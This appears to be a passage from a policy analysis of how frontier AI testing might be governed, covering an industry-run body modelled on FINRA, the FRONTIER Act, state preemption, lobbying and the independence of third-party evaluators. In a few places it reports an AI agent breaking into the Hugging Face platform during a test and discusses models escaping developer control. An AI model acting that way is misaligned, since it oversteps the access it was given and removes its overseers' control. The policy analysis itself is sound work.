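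Thomas points out that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and has consistently concluded that self-regulation's advantages outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC is not a neutral judge, since it would have to do much of FINRA's work if FINRA disappeared. The record doesn't show that direct regulation would have been better, but it suggests that an industry-funded body can remain lenient toward large members even with a government supervisor and a majority of public governors, neither of which SAFA has yet promised.

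### Arguments for and against self-regulation

The supporters' simplest argument is that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISSI's entire $10 million budget would hire ten engineers, with nothing left for computing time. An industry-funded body also would not have to wait for Congress to approve its budget.

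A private body can also limit political influence. As Thomas notes, the president can now remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will, but not the directors of a private nonprofit. This is a serious advantage, given that CAISI had three leaders in 2026. It is smaller in practice because the White House can still threaten a developer with export controls, and the developer can put pressure on the board.

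Supporters also expect members to police one another. Every rule burdens some developers more than others, so Thomas argues that some member will always want it enforced. This may work better among thousands of brokers than among three developers. If Google reports a violation by OpenAI, OpenAI can look for one by Google in response, so both may decide it is wiser to keep quiet.

Having few members also makes it harder to enforce rules by expulsion. FINRA can expel a broker without affecting its coverage of the industry, whereas SAFA would lose a third of its founders if it expelled one of them. Thomas replies that a supervisor can watch a dozen developers much more closely than 3,000 brokers, but this depends on there being a supervisor.

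Nguyen and colleagues worry mainly about money. They compare developers who pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors only partly reassures them, because those governors may acquire conflicts of interest over time, which they call "composition drift". On a board like FINRA's, two governors with such conflicts would be enough to shift the majority.

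Their remedy is to split the work. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

Nguyen and colleagues' plan would remove the developers' financial hold over the specifications, though not their advantage in knowledge. Writing specifications costs far less than running tests, so the plan needs only a modest amount of outside money, but they do not say who would provide it. Thomas proposes funding an AI body through a charge on companies that sell computing power. That would spread the cost more widely, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon would pay much of it, and all three have a stake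 in developers' results.

The Cato Institute also objects, on constitutional grounds, that Congress cannot give a private body power to coerce companies unless the government supervises it. The more power SAFA got, the more the government would have to review its decisions, and the slower SAFA would become. Cato sees this in FINRA's history, where the SEC gradually took over more of the decisions. Cato would prefer several specialized private bodies, such as one for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks under the health department, with CAISSI setting a common minimum.

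Specialized bodies could learn from each other and would be harder for one coalition to control. But they would compete for the same few experts, and developers might steer a model toward the most lenient body, a danger that Cato acknowledges. Also, no existing agency is an obvious choice to handle loss of control over a model. Thomas would not regard the SEC's growing role as a failure, because supervision distinguishes his proposal from voluntary self-regulation.

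Secrecy would be a problem under any of these designs. A body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues want rules on classified information to be settled in advance, because security officials may otherwise classify more and more of the results. They also doubt that governments in Europe and Asia would accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

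Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who heads the safety nonprofit LawZero, understood why Hassabis wanted to start with a voluntary system but asked for a precise plan to make it compulsory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The reported plan for SAFA includes certified auditors but no date or procedure for making the system compulsory. Most of the case for a FINRA for AI assumes the body would be backed by law, so it gives SAFA only limited support.

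### The cost of leaving

A broker that loses its FINRA membership is more or less out of business, so Alpine Securities went to court when FINRA wanted to expel it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

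A developer that left SAFA would lose some reputation and perhaps a few customers. Suppose each day of testing costs a developer $10 million in delayed sales, and leaving would cost it $200 million because some banks and hospitals insist on certified models. It will accept up to 20 days of testing. A second developer has the same daily cost but fewer such customers, so leaving would cost it only $50 million, and it will leave if the rule exceeds five days. If SAFA wants to keep both, it can require at most five days of testing, the limit set by the developer that would lose less by leaving.

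The government could raise that limit without a new licensing law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that comply with standards CAISSI has approved. If those contracts were worth another $200 million to each developer, the second developer would accept up to 25 days. It would have less influence over the rule because leaving would cost it more.

A member that left would also know what its rivals had disclosed about their incidents and unreleased models, and they would know the same about it. The founders may therefore share less with SAFA than a good test requires, at least until they trust each other to stay.

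### Where antitrust law limits cooperation

SAFA's founders compete for customers, and US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They run little legal risk by agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking skills, because each can still decide what to sell and when. An agreement to wait 60 days before every release, or to train new models more slowly, looks much more like a cartel's limit on output.

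A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public. An agreement among developers to slow down together therefore carries the greatest legal risk, even though it would do the most to keep those who test carefully from falling behind their competitors.

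Certification also carries risks. If customers relied on SAFA's certificate and SAFA refused it to a start-up, the start-up could claim, as Hydrolevel did, that its competitors had used a standard to keep it out of the market. The 2004 statute that gives standards bodies some protection requires a balance of interests, which three competing developers would struggle to show. It also doesn't protect the companies that take part.

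FINRA avoids most of this because Congress built self-regulation into securities law and the SEC supervises it. Thomas wants Congress to write a similar exception for AI safety. He suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows government-sponsored agreements between companies, to give a voluntary body antitrust protection. The body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISSI for approval, so the founders would have to accept some of the oversight that their September plan left out.

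## How do legislatures share out influence differently?

Congress could give a body like SAFA the force of law, and it could also write its own testing rules. Members of Congress answer to voters rather than to the companies that would have to take the tests. No single chair controls the process, because a bill has to pass through committees, two chambers and the president, and developers can still challenge the resulting law in court. The leading federal bill on frontier models, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), had not become law by early December 2026, but its first months show who can delay or rewrite a bill.

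### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors. The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It has three tiers, and companies in a higher tier also carry the duties of the tiers below. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

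| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

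A company must pass both financial tests to move up. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, without a yearly audit, and so would start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a cosponsor, presents this as a strength in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), because it leaves smaller innovators free to build.

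The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass, as long as the framework met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. The verification organization instead judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Its benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

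Verification organizations would get much better access than METR had in June. A very large developer would have to give them the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The organizations would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unfavorable finding. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but the Commerce Department could review redactions that looked too broad.

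A bad report would not stop a release by itself. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verification organization then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Developers that refuse access or skip a report face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill lists no fine for rejecting a recommendation, although it lets the Commerce Department decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory.

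The strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A verification organization that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to agree with the finding.

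Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for mandatory government review, which would give officials the job that the FRONTIER Act gives to private organizations. Government reviewers would depend on Congress for funding instead of on developers' business, and CAISI's small budget suggests that Congress might not give them enough.

OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work. The bill exempts start-ups from the expensive duties, so OpenAI's support doesn't fit well with the theory that large companies favor costly rules to hurt smaller rivals. OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier. It might still gain from the bill's limits on state law, which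 would replace several sets of rules with one.

### Committees decide what gets a hearing

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

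Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as one bill. Each chair could have delayed it, so the sponsors split it into separate bills by committee. The House Science Committee approved 11 of them in July, mostly on topics such as research and training, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

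The safety rules went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. As of September 9, LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action after introduction. Obernolte, who told a conference that the process was "frustratingly slow," hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

A bill normally gets a subcommittee hearing where experts testify, a subcommittee session to amend it, and then a full committee vote, but the chair can skip some of these steps. When the House debated a rural broadband bill, one member complained in the Congressional Record that Energy and Commerce had gone straight to a full committee vote, so members had no chance to hear experts on the text. An ANSI member in the same position would have grounds for a procedural appeal, while a member of Congress can do little but complain.

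A chair doesn't control every bill on a subject, however. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. His bill would give the Homeland Security Department the power to shut down dangerous models, so it went to the Homeland Security Committee instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Two days before Lieu introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a breach that started in a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use.

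Committees also defend their jurisdiction from each other. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it. A new panel could speed up AI legislation, but it would also leave developers with fewer people to persuade.

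### How many votes it takes

In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills come to the floor and usually which amendments members may offer. They can also use suspension of the rules, under which a bill can't be amended on the floor and needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. This works best for bills that few members would vote against. The Congressional Record shows the House passing a public lands bill this way.

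The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a bill, so 41 senators can block one that the majority wants. If the president vetoes a bill that Congress has passed, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The table uses those numbers and assumes that every member votes and no Democrat breaks with the party.

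| Stage from January 2027 | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, ordinary vote | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| House, suspension of the rules | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate, ending debate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| House, overriding a veto | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate, overriding a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A sponsor therefore has to satisfy more than just the median member. The decisive senator is roughly the fourth most willing Republican if the president will sign the bill, and the eleventh if he opposes it. Like a consensus requirement in a standards body, these hurdles protect existing rules.

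Bills face fewer hurdles in parliamentary systems. If Australia needs legislation for the AI regulator that it planned in November 2026, the government can rely on its majority in the lower house, which largely follows the cabinet's agenda. It would still need votes from other parties in the Senate, but no president could veto the bill. A developer there has fewer chances to stop a bill but gains more by persuading the responsible minister.

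### Bills that Congress can't easily refuse

Some bills, most reliably the annual defense authorization, are so important that members hesitate to vote them down. Whoever negotiates the defense bill's final text can add an unrelated provision, which members must accept to pass the rest. This resembles a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a committee's drafter, except that members fear a gap in defense policy if they refuse.

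In 2025 the industry's allies tried this route by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, attached to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times. The drafters of must-pass bills therefore have less power when opponents notice a provision and can force a separate vote on it.

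Several groups want to use the fiscal 2027 defense bill to pass AI measures. House leaders of both parties support adding limits on AI chip exports. In the Senate, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a section on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks", printed in the Congressional Record. Its opening definitions include the antitrust laws, which matter to developers who want to work together on security. A few paragraphs in a defense bill could make a body like SAFA easier to run without most voters ever hearing about them.

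### What the November election changed

Before the November election, Obernolte had more influence than his Democratic coauthor because his party controlled the House and he had an unusual amount of technical knowledge. Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes him as a former video game developer who left a doctoral program in AI with a master's degree. Since the election, his coauthor has needed him less.

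On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It would let stronger state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. She had not published the full text by November 29.

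Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He would reject any bill that stops states from going further. The original FRONTIER Act will expire if it hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Democrats would decide which version gets a hearing.

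Democrats can draft a bill alone, but to enact it they need four Republican senators' votes and President Trump's signature. A prominent Republican coauthor makes both more likely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

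The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have cared only about electricity bills. Still, Stigler's explanation of capture depends on the public not paying attention. Legislators who expect voters to notice have a reason to resist the industry, whereas SAFA's founders will never face an election in which outsiders can replace them.

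### State laws change the bargaining

Developers who dislike state AI laws need Congress to act, but supporters of those laws do not. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect minors and apply general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law this provision targets.

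California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the federal bill. If other states pass stricter laws, the lack of a federal law will be worse for developers, so they should be willing to accept a stricter one in exchange for a single set of rules.

The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The July bill covers fewer subjects but sets no end date. At a December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year provision, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill's indefinite ban.

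The limit on state law has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply on enactment, but the federal duties on frameworks and audits would begin a year later. During that year, a developer might have to follow neither the state rules nor their federal replacements. A later start date for the limit would close this gap.

Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum, or floor. That would protect state laws but remove most of what developers hoped to gain. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks Congress should copy the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, so a strict floor might give companies more uniformity than a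 lenient one.

State legislatures face their own pressures. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. After it passed a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

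Industry groups sometimes lose in the states too. CCIA, a trade group, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company may defeat most of the bills it dislikes and still have to comply with the few that pass, especially when one comes from California.

### Hearings and courts

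The election's fastest effect will be on investigations. On January 3, Democratic committee chairs will gain the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, which requires neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised, and Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is among the likely subjects.

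A hearing can reveal how a testing standard was set, as happened with the boiler letter, though it can't set one itself. Congress could ask who drafted SAFA's rules, which proposals its founders rejected, and whether evaluators softened their reports. But committee chairs choose the targets, and they may be more interested in embarrassing their opponents than in learning about test methods.

Courts make the final decision on what a statute means, which gives companies and states another chance to change a rule. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify the baseline for deciding whether a state obligation is "new". California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 imposes nothing new, and a developer could cite the summary from Trahan's office in reply. A federal floor would raise a different question. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but covered fewer companies than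 the federal law, a judge would have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

A lawsuit can affect a law even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it before any court had decided the case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC has also challenged the administration's attempts to override state laws without Congress, including an executive order and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement.

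Developers could challenge the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders in court, but only after some delay. A company could first ask the Secretary of Commerce for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Except for constitutional claims, the company could not go to court until the provisional order became final, which might be 45 days later. That is a long wait for a company with a new product, but perhaps a reasonable one if a model has just escaped the company's control.

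The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, except through these orders. This would limit the kind of informal pressure that disabled Anthropic's model in June. An official could still give a different reason for a restriction, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

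### Lobbying and election money

Companies have no votes in Congress, but they can help elect its members. AI companies and their investors funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 election. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It favors one national framework over separate state laws. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million in 2025.

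Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own committees. Both figures date from early in the campaign, so total spending by November was probably higher.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Other state legislators may have taken this as a warning that a safety bill could hurt them politically. Anthropic's donation offered them some protection. On a board with only three developers, the evaluators might have no comparable ally if the companies agreed with one another.

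Ordinary lobbying costs less. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, including many besides AI in Meta's case, so they don't measure the effort behind any particular bill.

Lobbyists also supply numbers that busy legislators may repeat. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. A legislator without economists on staff may struggle to come up with a better figure.

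Despite its spending, the industry has not achieved its main goal of getting Congress to override state AI laws. But the 99-to-1 vote was on a simple and well-publicized provision. Lobbying probably works better on obscure details, such as whether a spending threshold should be $5 billion or $10 billion.

### Industry bodies and Congress compared

The table compares Congress with a voluntary body that developers run, such as the planned SAFA. Industry bodies vary, and one with legal backing, like FINRA, falls between the two columns.

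| | Voluntary industry body | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Existing members or the board admit new ones | Voters elect members |
| Voting weight | Whatever the charter provides, perhaps one vote per company | One vote per member, with two senators for every state regardless of population |
| Agenda control | Founders, the board and drafting groups | Committee chairs, majority leaders and negotiators of must-pass bills |
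| Exit | A developer can leave | A developer must comply or give up business in the country |
| Transparency | Whatever the charter requires | Bills, most votes and most hearings are public, but negotiations usually aren't |
| Speed | Weeks or months if members agree | Often years |
| Expertise | Strong, especially on members' own models | Limited, with heavy reliance on agencies, witnesses and lobbyists |
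| Enforcement | Loss of membership or a certificate | Fines, court orders and sometimes prison |
| Appeal | Mostly internal and procedural | Courts and the next election |

Legislatures differ most from voluntary bodies in how easily developers can leave. Congress doesn't need the most reluctant developer's agreement, so it can require 30 days of testing even if every developer would prefer five. Developers can still threaten to keep a model out of a market, but that threat is more credible against a single state than against the whole country.

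The industry body would keep its speed advantage even after a bill passed. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for verification organizations. If the department licensed the first organization the day it finished the rules, very large developers would have another year to hire one. The first assessments could therefore come a year and a half after the president signed the bill.

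### Who fills in the details

Legislators are unlikely to write rules on cheating attempts or test harnesses into a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, each organization that wants a license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would approve or reject the whole plan. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for licensed verifiers, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". That is sensible in a field where tests become useless within months, but Congress would be leaving most testing decisions to an official and a few private organizations.

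The official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The bill doesn't mention Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for frameworks, set the rules on conflicts of interest, and license verification organizations. The public could comment on draft regulations, as in most federal rulemaking, but developers have the resources to submit longer comments than anyone else.

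The Under Secretary could block the law's most demanding requirement by doing nothing. Very large developers must hire a verification organization within a year after the department licenses the first one that can take on work, so the duty would never begin if the department never issued a license. An administration that disliked the law could therefore disable this requirement without asking Congress to repeal anything. A fixed deadline, with CAISSI doing the assessments until private organizations were ready, would prevent this.

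The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies. But if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with half the computing power, some of those models could fall below 10^26 operations, and only a new law could bring them under the rules.

Very large developers would choose which licensed organization assesses them. An organization that wanted more customers might therefore design a lenient method. Several provisions work against this:

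- An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
- The Under Secretary must revoke a license if models that the organization verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings.
- The government's audit office would report to Congress every year on how independent the verification organizations are.

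The bill itself forbids payment for the yearly compliance audit from depending on the result, but it leaves such rules for verification organizations to the Under Secretary. It also protects these organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of willful misconduct. Few organizations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection means a careless one could lose little besides its license.

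Industry bodies could also influence the details. Developers' frameworks would have to describe how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". If SAFA published the only detailed standard for testing agents, developers could cite it, verification organizations could build it into their plans, and the Under Secretary might use it as a starting point for regulations. The federal preference for private consensus standards would help SAFA only if it met the requirements on openness and balance.

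In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. The organizations would have proposed their own methods for the attorney general's approval, much as in the FRONTIER Act. Another California bill, AB 1405, dealt with auditors' conduct. Its 2025 version would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency that also took complaints about them. Enrollment makes auditors easier to identify and hold responsible, but it doesn't define what counts as a good audit.

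An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom reported in June 2025 that outside assessment should supplement developers' own testing. It also advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies a law should cover. It left the test methods to others. Under both the California proposal and the FRONTIER Act, organizations applying for a license would write the first draft of those methods.

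## Which safeguards limit capture, and what do they cost?

Licensed assessors might favor lenient test methods if they write their own, and so might a body run by developers. Safeguards against this make leniency less rewarding or easier to notice. Each one also has a drawback, usually expense, delay or demands on the time of the few people who know how to test frontier models.

### Who pays and who chooses

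The strongest evidence on how to pay and assign auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires some polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants that chose and paid their own auditors. About half the plants, picked at random, instead received randomly assigned auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate reports. The remaining plants kept the original arrangement.

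Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was about 59 percent. The new arrangement made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

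The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the pool or the repeated measurements. Conditions in Gujarat were also more favorable than those in frontier evaluation. The plants had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator could close them. An auditor can measure a chimney without much help from the owner, whereas an evaluator often needs the developer to explain what the tests are showing. Random assignment also offers less protection when only four or five organizations are qualified. Repeated measurement would probably transfer best, because a second team could rerun a sample of the tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

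AI evaluators seem to feel the same pressure as the Gujarat auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

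A pool of qualified evaluators wouldn't help much if the developer still chose among them. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of giving a particular model a lenient report. If an outsider assigns one at random, the chance of a lenient report is 20 percent. If the developer can try all five and publish the report it likes best, the chance is 67 percent. Publishing every report would also solve this problem, but developers currently decide which assessments happen.

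Under outside assignment, a draw could send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills, so each danger would need a separate list of evaluators. The pool's managers would also decide who gets work, which would make them an obvious target for capture.

### Evaluators have interests too

METR reportedly has about $71 million in funding commitments and refused payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face breach. It can therefore more easily withstand losing a developer's goodwill, though it still needs developers to give it access. Redwood Research, which worked on the same investigation, is in a stronger position. In a reply to *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a Redwood representative wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence.

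Commercial evaluators have more to lose. Accenture advises companies on many subjects besides AI safety, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, does the evaluation work for Anthropic. Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee independence either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Those rules may be too strict for a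 field this small, but the disclosure at least lets readers consider those ties when judging METR's reports.

Evaluators also gain from rules that require their services. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis, and staff of METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. All signed in a personal capacity. Transluce now has an agreement with OpenAI, SecureBio works with Anthropic, and METR works with both. The letter may still be right, and many signatories are academics who don't sell evaluations. But if evaluators wrote rules requiring far more testing than safety needs, that could also be capture.

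Demand for evaluators is already growing. In September, California's governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require developers to embed evaluators.

### What the Forum and CDT ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 18, 2026 sets five minimum conditions: independence, several evaluators per company, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of privileged employees. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, publish their methods and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions would have a time limit and protect only interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security. The company could not sue evaluators in retaliation for unflattering conclusions.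 Access would include private conversations with staff, but not sensitive data belonging to customers or other outsiders.

CDT lists eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. According to Jefferson Public Radio, its guidelines for policymakers call for experts in fields such as mental health, privacy and cybersecurity, and for audits that examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Voluntary evaluators may have franker conversations, but only at companies that invite them in.

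### What developers have agreed to

Editorial control was a sticking point. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

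On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed on November 16. The table compares the terms for METR and Apollo, the two sets known in most detail. The METR terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the Apollo terms come from thezvi and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

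| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own |
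| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them in public | May cover evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo may explain their effect |
| What staff say | Terms not reported | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to the Forum's conditions, although the letter's exceptions don't cover the ban on seeing model architecture. Apollo's rule on conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined, unless it finds other proof.

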